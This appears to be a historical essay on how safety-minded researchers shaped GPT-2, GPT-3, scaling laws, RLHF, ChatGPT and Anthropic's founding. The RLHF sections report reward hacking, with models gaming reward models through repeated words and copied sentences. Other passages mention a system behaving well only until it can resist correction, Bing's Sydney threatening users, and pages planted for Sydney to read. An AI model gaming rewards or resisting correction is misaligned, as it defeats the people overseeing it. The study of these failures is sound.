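E is the error that remains even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by too little training. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. The best division minimizes the sum of the two added errors. If the exponents α and β are about equal, model size and data should grow at the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the division in three ways, and each time found that model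 size should grow as computation to a power between 0.46 and 0.50. Ten times the computation should therefore go toward training a model about three times larger on about three times as much text.

The two teams disagreed largely because of a choice about the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each step of training. Researchers normally lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and measured performance along the way. Measuring early in a long schedule makes short training look worse than it is, since the learning rate is still too high then. Hoffmann and colleagues say this distortion contributed to the Kaplan team's conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Kaplan's team had also worked mostly with small models, many under 100 million parameters,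 and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation that DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on more than four times as much text. On an exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. They acknowledge that this is only one comparison at full scale, because such models cost too much to train many of them. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to reproduce the analysis from partly reconstructed data, questions the very narrow confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for one of their methods. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the result as a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, but adds that the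 rule minimizes only the cost of training. Companies now often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run.

By this standard GPT-3 was badly undertrained, with fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model of its size needed between 3.7 and 4.2 trillion tokens, which would have taken at least 12 times as much computation. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. OpenAI should therefore have used the 3.14 × 10²³ operations it spent on GPT-3 to train a model of about 51 billion parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, on about a trillion tokens.

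Other companies copied the mistake, which helps in measuring the cohort's influence. Hoffmann and colleagues list several large models that followed GPT-3, with between 178 and 530 billion parameters, all trained on about 300 billion tokens. They attribute the pattern to Kaplan's paper and GPT-3's example. Companies working independently would probably not have chosen the same number. Someone who wishes AI had advanced more slowly might be glad that two years of computation were wasted, but the same papers had helped persuade those companies to use that computation.

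### Who did what on the three papers

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), which introduced GPT-2, has six authors. It marks Radford and Jeffrey Wu as equal contributors, and Amodei and Sutskever as another equal pair, but unlike the other two papers, it does not describe anyone's work. The table covers the four people who co-wrote all three papers and the other authors who matter most to the question.

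| Person | GPT-2 (2019) | Scaling laws (2020) | GPT-3 (2020) | At Anthropic by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Author | Gave guidance throughout | Designed and led the research; helped to build and train the models | Yes |
| Tom Brown | – | Helped to write the model code | First-named author; helped to build and train the models | Yes |
| Jared Kaplan | – | Led the research with McCandlish | Used scaling laws to guide the size of model and data | Yes |
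| Sam McCandlish | – | Led the research with Kaplan | Led the analysis of scaling | Yes |
| Ben Mann | – | – | Helped to build and train the models; prepared data | Yes |
| Tom Henighan | – | Tested an older type of network | Helped to build the tests | Yes |
| Amanda Askell | – | – | Ran tests on human readers with Girish Sastry | Yes |
| Jack Clark | – | – | Led the analysis of ethical impacts | Yes |
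| Daniel Ziegler | – | – | Helped to build the models | No |
| Alec Radford | Author, named first | Helped with model code and data | First showed that language models learn from examples in a prompt; prepared data; advised | No |
| Jeffrey Wu | Author, named second | Helped to prepare data | Helped to build the models | No |
| Rewon Child | Author | Helped to write the model code | Helped to work out how to split a model across many chips | No |
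| Ilya Sutskever | Author | – | Argued early for scaling; advised five colleagues | No |

Amodei's part in GPT-3 is well documented. The contribution statement credits him with designing and leading the research, and Hao reports the same. When he left OpenAI in December 2020, the company said he had worked with the team to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had set its research direction jointly with Sutskever. Companies tend to be generous in farewell notices, but this one agrees with documents from before the split.

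Brown helped build the model, which was the kind of engineering he had joined OpenAI to do. Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a very large model would keep improving, and used their formulas to decide how large to make it and how much text to use. Without that prediction, the sceptics at OpenAI would have had a stronger case for growing the models gradually.

Radford's record is the best reason not to describe the GPT series as a product of AI safety. He is one of four people who co-wrote all three papers, along with Amodei, Wu and Child, and he began the work before Amodei's group became involved. Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever wrote the 2018 GPT-1 paper, and none of them had come to OpenAI through safety recruitment. Sutskever's enthusiasm for scaling was also his own. Brown and colleagues call him an early advocate of it, which matches what Hao heard. Many others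 who did essential work on GPT-3 had no known link to safety. Nick Ryder helped build and train the models, Prafulla Dhariwal wrote an early version of the code and found ways to save memory, and Scott Gray wrote the fast low-level programs that ran on the chips.

How many authors count as safety people depends on the test used. The strictest requires a safety job, a safety paper or a stated safety motive from before the work. Amodei, Brown, Ziegler and Askell all pass it; Askell had written a 2019 paper with Geoffrey Irving on why AI safety needed social scientists. A looser test also counts anyone who had joined Anthropic by 2021, and the four other people who analysed GPT-3's possible harms: Sandhini Agarwal on fairness, Sastry on human readers, Ariel Herbert-Voss on misuse, and Gretchen Krueger, who edited the policy sections and searched them for weaknesses.

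| Paper | Authors | Safety people, strict test | Safety people, loose test | At Anthropic by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) |
| Scaling laws | 10 | 2 (20%) | 5 (50%) | 5 (50%) |
| GPT-3 | 31 | 4 (13%) | 13 (42%) | 8 (26%) |

Wu later did alignment research at OpenAI, and including him would add one to each of the safety counts. The loose test also relies on hindsight. Joining a company in 2021 that advertises its concern for safety is some evidence of what a person cared about in 2019, but people also follow colleagues they like working with, as Kaplan joked he had done. The evidence is slightly stronger for McCandlish and Henighan, because the founders say the safety team did the scaling research, but that statement is about the team and doesn't establish what either man wanted.

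### What the author lists leave out

The cohort's influence on GPT-3 was much larger than its share of the author list. On the strict test, safety people make up 13% of GPT-3's authors, but they include both the leader of the research and the first-named author. A count of names gives Amodei the same weight as someone who optimized a cluster of computers. Any similar judgement about GPT-2 is less secure because its paper has no contribution statement, and it depends heavily on Hao's interviews.

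Some safety researchers helped with papers they did not co-author. Brown and colleagues thank Irving and Paul Christiano, who both worked on safety at OpenAI, for early discussions about scaling language models. Irving and Jacob Steinhardt read drafts of the GPT-2 paper, which tells us very little about how much they contributed. The early discussions could have mattered more, since they happened before OpenAI had committed to scaling, but nobody has published what Irving and Christiano said, and they may have urged caution.

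The author lists also omit people with no safety background, so adding the missing names would not always raise the cohort's share. David Luan co-wrote the GPT-2 paper but appears only in GPT-3's acknowledgements, for his initial support in scaling up the project. Google employees helped with the infrastructure for GPT-2. OpenAI's supercomputing staff made it possible to train GPT-3. Altman, who backed the plan to use all of Microsoft's chips, is not listed as an author.

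Contribution statements are prone to bias because the people they describe usually write them. Ten people wrote the GPT-3 paper, and six of them had moved to Anthropic by the end of 2021. There is no sign that they exaggerated their roles, and the other four included Radford. Even an accurate statement shows only who did a job, not whether somebody else would have done it a year later.

### The staged release of GPT-2

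The same group that wanted larger models also tried to control how they reached the public. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 and the company's decision not to release the full model. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead and called the decision an experiment. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or produce spam and abuse in bulk. These were deliberate misuses, whereas *Concrete Problems* had dealt with accidents. Amodei, Clark, Radford and Sutskever were among the seven people who wrote the post.

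OpenAI admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to allow time to discuss what AI researchers should publish. In May it adopted a plan, which it called a staged release, to publish each larger version only after some study of the previous one. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the complete 1.5 billion nine months after the first announcement.

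Outside commentators immediately disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching organization fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model. Its author did not claim to know which side was right, but thought the case for release had received little careful attention.

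OpenAI used the delay to arrange research with four outside institutions on misuse by extremists, bias, the detection of machine-written text and people's ability to recognize it. In the most worrying result, from Cornell, readers took GPT-2's output for genuine news nearly as often as they did articles from The New York Times, according to MIT Technology Review. The Cornell team also found that larger versions brought diminishing returns in fooling people, which weakened the case for holding back the largest one.

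Solaiman and colleagues found very little actual misuse on public forums. They did find some talk of it, mostly from people with a poor grasp of the technology, but this had declined by mid-May. They thought press coverage of the original announcement had prompted the talk, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the interest it was meant to prevent. They conceded that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

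The low level of misuse could mean either that the delay gave people time to prepare or that GPT-2 was never dangerous enough to need a delay. The forum evidence favours the second explanation, since the researchers saw no sign of anyone building spam or phishing tools even after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version.

The delay did not prevent others from reproducing GPT-2, roughly as OpenAI had expected. Students at Brown University reproduced it and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also reproduced it and planned to publish, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His decision is probably the clearest case of the policy changing what someone did. Solaiman and colleagues report that other organizations also became more cautious. The Allen Institute for AI and the University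 of Washington released a comparable model in steps, and Hugging Face held back some of its own models, though it is less clear that they did so because of OpenAI.

Staged release continued after this episode. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman wrote that some people still recommended it, though as the main contributor to OpenAI's report she was not a neutral judge. She also gave an example of it failing. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, but somebody leaked the model 12 days later. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and let customers send it requests. This gave the company more control than publishing the model would have, but it was also a way to sell access.

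### How the case for scaling reached DeepMind

Irving, a research lead in OpenAI's safety group, moved to DeepMind in October 2019. Hao reports that he soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI. He argued in it for scaling up language models and for what people at OpenAI called the pure language hypothesis, roughly the idea that a system could become generally intelligent by learning from language alone. DeepMind was then better known for systems that learned to play games.

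Irving, like Amodei, had a safety reason for wanting capable language models. In 2018 he and two colleagues proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, so that one system would expose another's errors. This requires models that can follow an argument. At DeepMind his Scalable Alignment team worked mainly with large language models because people can communicate with them and because the models can themselves cause harm.

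The team counted the research on Gopher, the model that Chinchilla later beat, among its own work. The contribution statement in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, lists Irving among the people who designed the model and its training strategy. He is also the paper's last author, a position that in machine learning usually goes to a senior leader of the project. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, considerably more than GPT-3, so building it was capabilities research, regardless of how Irving's team intended to use it.

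The memo's own effect is uncertain. Hao writes that GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and GPT-3 appeared months after Irving arrived. The memo probably prepared some people to take the result seriously, and Irving's experience at OpenAI must have been useful once the work began. A safety researcher had also led the research on GPT-3, so the cohort contributed to both things that Hao says moved DeepMind towards scaling.

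DeepMind then improved on what it had taken from OpenAI. The Chinchilla paper, published three months after Gopher, had 22 authors. They included Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud, Trevor Cai and Jack Rae, who had been named with Irving as designers of Gopher, but not Irving.

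## How learning from human preferences passed from safety research into products

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but it often failed to do what a user asked. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). A user who asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get text about the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because the model predicted how a random web page would continue.

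OpenAI's remedy was RLHF, the method that had taught a simulated figure to do backflips in 2017. Christiano co-wrote all four of the main papers that took the method from that experiment to GPT-3, and Amodei co-wrote the first three. RLHF is the clearest case of the cohort's safety research reaching a product. Some people who worry about advanced AI think its use in products did harm by making AI profitable sooner.

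### How the training works

Developers use RLHF when they can recognize good behaviour but can't write a rule for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. In the first step of the paper's method, the system produces two outputs and a person picks the better one. People are more consistent when comparing outputs than when scoring them.

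The developers then train a second network, called the reward model, to give every output a score, r. They adjust it until the scores predict people's choices as well as possible, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win.

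Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. Then exp(0.5 − 1.5) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Training widens the gap between the scores a little if the person picks A and narrows it if they pick B. The correction is proportional to the probability the reward model gave the rejected option, which is 27% if the person picks A and 73% if they pick B. A surprising choice therefore changes the reward model almost three times as much as an expected one.

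After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score outputs that nobody has looked at. The developers use those scores as rewards and train the original system to earn high ones. But the reward model only approximates what people want, and a system that trains against it for long enough will find outputs that score well and are bad. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

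reward = r − β × ln(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original model)

Suppose β, which sets the strength of the penalty, is 0.1, and the new model is 20 times as likely as the original to write answer A. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the reward falls from 1.5 to 1.2. If 50 tokens of gibberish score 3.0, and the new model has become 2.2 times as likely to write each token, the penalty is about 3.9, which more than cancels the score. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues rewarded cheerful writing without the penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), their model produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

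Errors in the scores can still do harm despite the penalty. In theory, the best model under this formula multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r ÷ β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. With β at 0.1, one extra point multiplies an output's probability relative to a rival's by about 22,000, even if the reward model awarded that point by mistake.

### From backflips to summaries

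Christiano had been writing about this approach since 2015. Most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it impractical, because human judgement is expensive and a system may need thousands of hours of practice to learn a video game. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered testing the idea with simulated judgements. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that an experiment with real people would be more convincing.

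Christiano and colleagues, three of whom worked at DeepMind, asked people to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and a reward model trained on their judgments scored the rest. On eight tasks with simulated robots, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the system receives its true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. Human feedback beat the ordinary method at Enduro, a driving game, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. At Qbert, the system never got beyond the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

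The backflip, for which nobody had known how to write a reward by hand, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation. These figures answered the objection about expense. The researchers also found the kind of failure that *Concrete Problems* had described a year earlier. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, so it played endless rallies.

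Applying the method to language took longer. Radford helped Christiano build a prototype in mid-2017, but it used an older kind of network and did not look promising enough to scale up. Irving joined OpenAI at about that time, convinced that language was the most important area to study, and in 2018 he started a larger team. That team, Ziegler and colleagues, applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

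The method worked well for style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the new model's cheerful or descriptive writing to the original's at least 86% of the time. Summaries were harder. With 60,000 human judgements, the model learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The contractors judging the summaries preferred these copies to summaries written by people, but they liked the first three sentences of the article even better.

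Copying is a safe way to avoid false statements, and a judge in a hurry can easily check for it. The researchers had told the contractors to penalize inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, so the reward model learned to favor copying, which the researchers had not wanted. A programming error that reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep showed that the method could also train a model effectively toward the wrong goal. The contractors had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

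Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning from human judgement mattered "both from a capability and safety perspective". They published this three years before ChatGPT, when they had no commercial success to explain, so at least some of the researchers knew from the start that the work would make language models more useful.

Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the team returned to Reddit posts with larger models and supervised the contractors much more closely. Contractors now agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. In 61% of comparisons, the judges preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to ones written by people. For a model ten times larger that had only learned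 to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

The team also found that light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse. The reward model's scores kept rising as quality fell, and eventually they were negatively correlated with people's choices.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

Some of the team then tried to put the method into production, and Ryan Lowe ended up leading this work. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike took over the original team. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied RLHF to the full range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Only about 4% of those requests were for summaries, and almost half were for original writing.

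The researchers hired about 40 contractors and first had them write good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 requests. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 requests. This was efficient because ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it in reinforcement learning on 31,000 requests to produce InstructGPT.

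The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, it was no less biased, and when a user asked for toxic text, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, so the model mostly followed the user's intentions, which is only part of what people mean by safety.

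RLHF also needed little computation. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The team concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment than building bigger ones, at least for the company's customers. Safety researchers could read this as proof that alignment need not be expensive, and a sales department could see it as a way to improve the product at very little expense.

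In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers, who had been able to try them for more than a year. OpenAI described this as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. It released ChatGPT that November, having trained it with the same methods, except that contractors also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Leike later said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors, and that the same basic models had been available to customers for almost a year.

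As of 2026, this recipe is only one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Reasoning models, which Noam Brown helped to develop, learn largely from rewards for results that a program can check, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. AI models that follow written principles make many of the judgements that contractors made in 2022. Some developers train on the comparisons directly, without a reward model. Human preferences still matter for qualities that are hard to check automatically, such as tone.

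### Christiano's defence

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's success, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He had never expected the basic method to be enough for very powerful systems. People can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a capable system might behave well only until it was strong enough to stop anyone from correcting it. But most of the schemes he hoped would deal with these problems, such as Irving's debates between AI systems, also rely on learning from expensive human judgements, so nobody could build them until the basic method worked. Researchers with a working version could also study its failures directly instead of only arguing about what would go wrong.

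Christiano then responded to objections. One was that RLHF hides problems, because a model trained to please its judges may do things that only look good. He replied that researchers can still train models without it, and that companies would otherwise cover up the same problems with cruder methods. Another was that training on human evaluations can't work for powerful AI. He accepted that most of the benefits he claimed would disappear if this were true, but he thought the case for it was weak.

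The objection that matters most for judging the cohort is that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano thought RLHF had contributed little to profits so far, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would certainly have developed it as it became more valuable. He also thought that holding it back would have led the public to underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly. He compared opposing RLHF on these grounds to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn voters against taxation.

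He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He estimated that his work had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, or perhaps a few days. He called these figures wild guesses, and he was judging his own work.

### How many weeks ChatGPT was worth

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, strongly disagreed. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, mainly by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF. In the argument that followed, both men estimated how much sooner artificial general intelligence would arrive because of ChatGPT.

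| Assumption | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Total AI investment in 2023 | $200–500 billion | Had a narrower definition in mind, then worked with Habryka's total |
| Investment added by ChatGPT | About $10 billion | Probably agreed, given that total |
| How directly the added money aims at general AI | 3–5 times as much effect as other AI spending | No such adjustment |
| What would have happened without ChatGPT | No certainty that others would have done the same | People would have noticed the progress by GPT-4's release |
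| RLHF's share of the effect | At least half | Small, because supervised training would have served nearly as well |
| Time by which ChatGPT brought general AI closer | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |

The $10 billion figure drew the most heated argument but turned out to matter least. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally. He guessed that this total varied by about half from year to year and that new products accounted for half of the variation, or between $50 billion and $125 billion. He thought it reasonable to attribute $10 billion of that to the most successful product. Once Christiano understood how broad the total was, he said he would probably accept the figure, which is between 2% and 5% of total spending.

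They disagreed more about what the money would do. Christiano thought that 2% to 5% more investment would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, and by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Habryka expected the money that followed ChatGPT to go to companies trying to build general AI, so he thought its effect would be three to five times as large. He said he had no measurements to support this multiplier. Applying it to Christiano's one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks must come from his other worry, a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between the companies far more intense.

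Both totals describe ChatGPT as a whole, and the two men were further apart on RLHF. Half of Habryka's estimate is four to eight weeks. Christiano estimated a few days for everything he did at OpenAI in those years, including his part in training language models. The two figures don't cover quite the same work, since other people also worked on RLHF, but they differ roughly tenfold. The gap depends mainly on whether ChatGPT would have succeeded without RLHF and whether somebody else would soon have developed it.

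Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded because it was free, easy to access and built for conversation, at a time when few people knew how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model with supervised training and one with RLHF, and the differences were real but modest. Habryka replied that good examples are hard to produce for everything a chatbot should avoid. He thought controversial remarks had been the main problem with earlier chatbots, and that RLHF gave much finer control over them. Christiano blamed the earlier failures on much weaker underlying models.

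The papers' results support Habryka on quality. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the largest InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. "Nearly as well" therefore seems generous to supervised training, although a preference rate measures how often one answer was better, not by how much. InstructGPT also took more human effort, because it was trained on rankings as well. Stiennon and colleagues had admitted the same gap, saying they could not afford to test supervised training on an equivalent amount of high-quality human writing. Habryka's argument depends on whether the public would have ignored a slightly worse ChatGPT, which none of these experiments measured.

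Christiano argued that Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something as good anyway, because he specialized in reinforcement learning and liked making useful things. Habryka was not convinced. He thought that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away from the work if colleagues had warned him. As evidence, he wanted an example of RLHF from a laboratory with no connection to Christiano, and he excluded Anthropic because so many of its people came from OpenAI. He also said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without a rival doing the same. The gap was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

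RLHF for language models would almost certainly have appeared without the cohort, because other researchers were already working on similar ideas. Christiano and colleagues listed many earlier experiments on learning from human ratings and described their own contribution as making the idea work at scale. In 2019 a separate group, Böhm and colleagues, trained a reward model on 2,500 human ratings of news summaries and then used it for reinforcement learning, at the same time as Ziegler and colleagues and on a smaller scale. The penalty for straying from the original model came from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others. The cohort added several years of engineering at the one company that had GPT-3, and it is harder to say who else would have done that by 2022.

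If RLHF was bound to arrive, so were its benefits for safety, and the cohort can claim credit only for the time it saved. Christiano accepted this, and said the point of doing RLHF early was to start sooner on what came next. He also admitted that what came next had gone badly. He had expected debate and similar schemes to start giving interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but was wrong about the model size they needed by a factor of about 100. He thought the best argument that the work had achieved little was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited small models.

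### The argument over Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known by its internal name, Sydney, soon insulted and threatened users. Habryka thought its behavior might settle the question of supervised training. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. If Gwern was right, Habryka argued, Sydney was the product of the next best method, and it was not fit to sell. Hostile users had been trying to provoke ChatGPT for longer, with much less disastrous results. Habryka predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix Sydney.

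Gwern added a reason to distrust the comparisons that Christiano had relied on. Tests on ordinary questions measure average performance, but a large company worries about the worst thing its chatbot will say to someone trying to embarrass it. Two models with almost equal scores could therefore differ greatly in commercial value. But Gwern also pointed out that users were planting web pages for Sydney to find when it searched, which they could not do with ChatGPT.

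Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while OpenAI's supervised model and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not, even though they also lacked RLHF. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he remained sceptical and offered to bet that Sydney would still have far worse failures than ChatGPT after more supervised training.

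Sydney is weak evidence about the value of RLHF. The argument rests on a guess about how Microsoft trained it, and Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in its access to the web and probably in the quality of its training data. It does lend some support to Habryka's claim that the commercial value of RLHF lies in preventing rare and embarrassing failures. The InstructGPT experiments would have largely missed this benefit because they measured how much people liked typical answers.

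### The stronger case for harm

Christiano thought his critics were wrong to focus on RLHF. He wrote to Habryka that the big argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped to train language models, and that RLHF was minor by comparison. This was a substantial concession, since he was defending his own record, and it is consistent with the amounts of computation involved. RLHF made GPT-3 much more useful with less than 2% of the computation used to train it, but it required a model that had already been trained.

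Work on language models and work on RLHF are hard to separate, however. By Christiano's own account, Irving's team had to build a lot of infrastructure for training large language models, because it was working in parallel with GPT-2. Amodei had also wanted stronger language models partly for human feedback. Some of the acceleration that Christiano attributed to language models therefore came from wanting to do RLHF.

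## The departures from OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic

Seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, the leader of that research left to start a rival company, Anthropic. Anthropic is probably the largest single consequence of the recruitment into safety, whether one counts it as a success or a failure. Many accounts describe its founders as the OpenAI safety team, which is only partly true. That version makes the recruiters look good because it describes people who gave up good jobs for their beliefs.

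### What both sides said in December 2020

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues, and gave no hint of a dispute. The group was planning a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he looked forward to working with them for years to come. Earlier that month Amodei had told staff that he was proud of their work together, and that he and OpenAI shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence. OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, products and partnerships, and Altman said that making AI safer was a key part of her new role.

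The announcement is good evidence of when Amodei left and poor evidence of why, since OpenAI now had paying customers to reassure.

Later accounts are often imprecise about the dates. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry* dates Amodei's exit to 2021 and describes him taking his sister Daniela and a dozen others with him. He had announced his departure by December 2020, and Anthropic dates its founding to January 2021. Roughly a dozen other former OpenAI researchers had joined by the first funding round that spring, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup*. The "handful" of December had therefore grown over several months, so people seem to have left gradually for a company they preferred rather than all at once.

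### Safety, trust and personal quarrels

According to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), the founders have said publicly that they left because they wanted a company that gave safety a clearer priority. Altman has come some way towards agreeing. He told The New Yorker that "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* treats this as his explanation for years of departures. He was talking about safety researchers in general, so the remark applies only indirectly to the 2020 departures.

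The more specific accounts all come from anonymous sources or from one side's papers. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also said that Altman and Amodei had personal conflicts.

Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by To Vima, gave more weight to personal grievances, which she described as a reason for the founders' departure alongside safety. Amodei had disagreed with Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, since 2016. According to a summary by The Decoder, he tried to minimize Brockman's influence over GPT-2 and GPT-3, and felt that colleagues left him out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. In 2020, according to eWeek, Altman called the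 Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of organizing negative feedback about him to the board, and the meeting ended in shouting. Amodei then said he would stay only if he could report directly to the board and never had to work with Brockman again, but neither condition was met.

The New Yorker gave a different account of what seems to be the same quarrel. It reported that Altman accused the pair of plotting a coup and then denied having said so, while Altman remembers accusing them only of political behaviour. According to Tech Brew, the magazine relied partly on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took at OpenAI. Notes taken at the time are usually more reliable than memories, but Amodei was a party to the quarrel.

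Safety and personal conflict may overlap as reasons for the departures. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous has to care whether the chief executive tells the truth, so a loss of trust in Altman would itself have been a safety concern. Amodei's wish to report directly to the board fits that reading, because the arrangement would have put the head of research beyond Altman's control. His refusal to work with Brockman looks more like a personal conflict.

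If the report of the two conditions is right, Amodei would have stayed at OpenAI under different management. The founders disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about who should control large language models and how carefully. They do not object to the models themselves in any of these accounts. They had done more than almost anyone to build such models, and their new company went on building them.

### Whether the safety team left

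The table gives each founder's position at OpenAI at the time of the split and at Anthropic in October 2026. The later positions and the shareholdings come from the company's stock market filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The last column multiplies the shares by $83, the price at which Anthropic sold stock to the public in November. This slightly overstates the founders' wealth, because the share totals include some options that they would have to pay to exercise.

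| Founder | Position at OpenAI | Position at Anthropic (October 2026) | Shares (millions) | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | Chief executive | 240.6 | $20.0 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | President and board chair | 241.4 | $20.0 billion |
| Tom Brown | Engineer; led the engineering of GPT-3 | Chief compute officer | 244.2 | $20.3 billion |
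| Jack Clark | Policy director | Head of the Anthropic Institute | 242.3 | $20.1 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | Consultant on scaling laws | Chief science officer | 242.4 | $20.1 billion |
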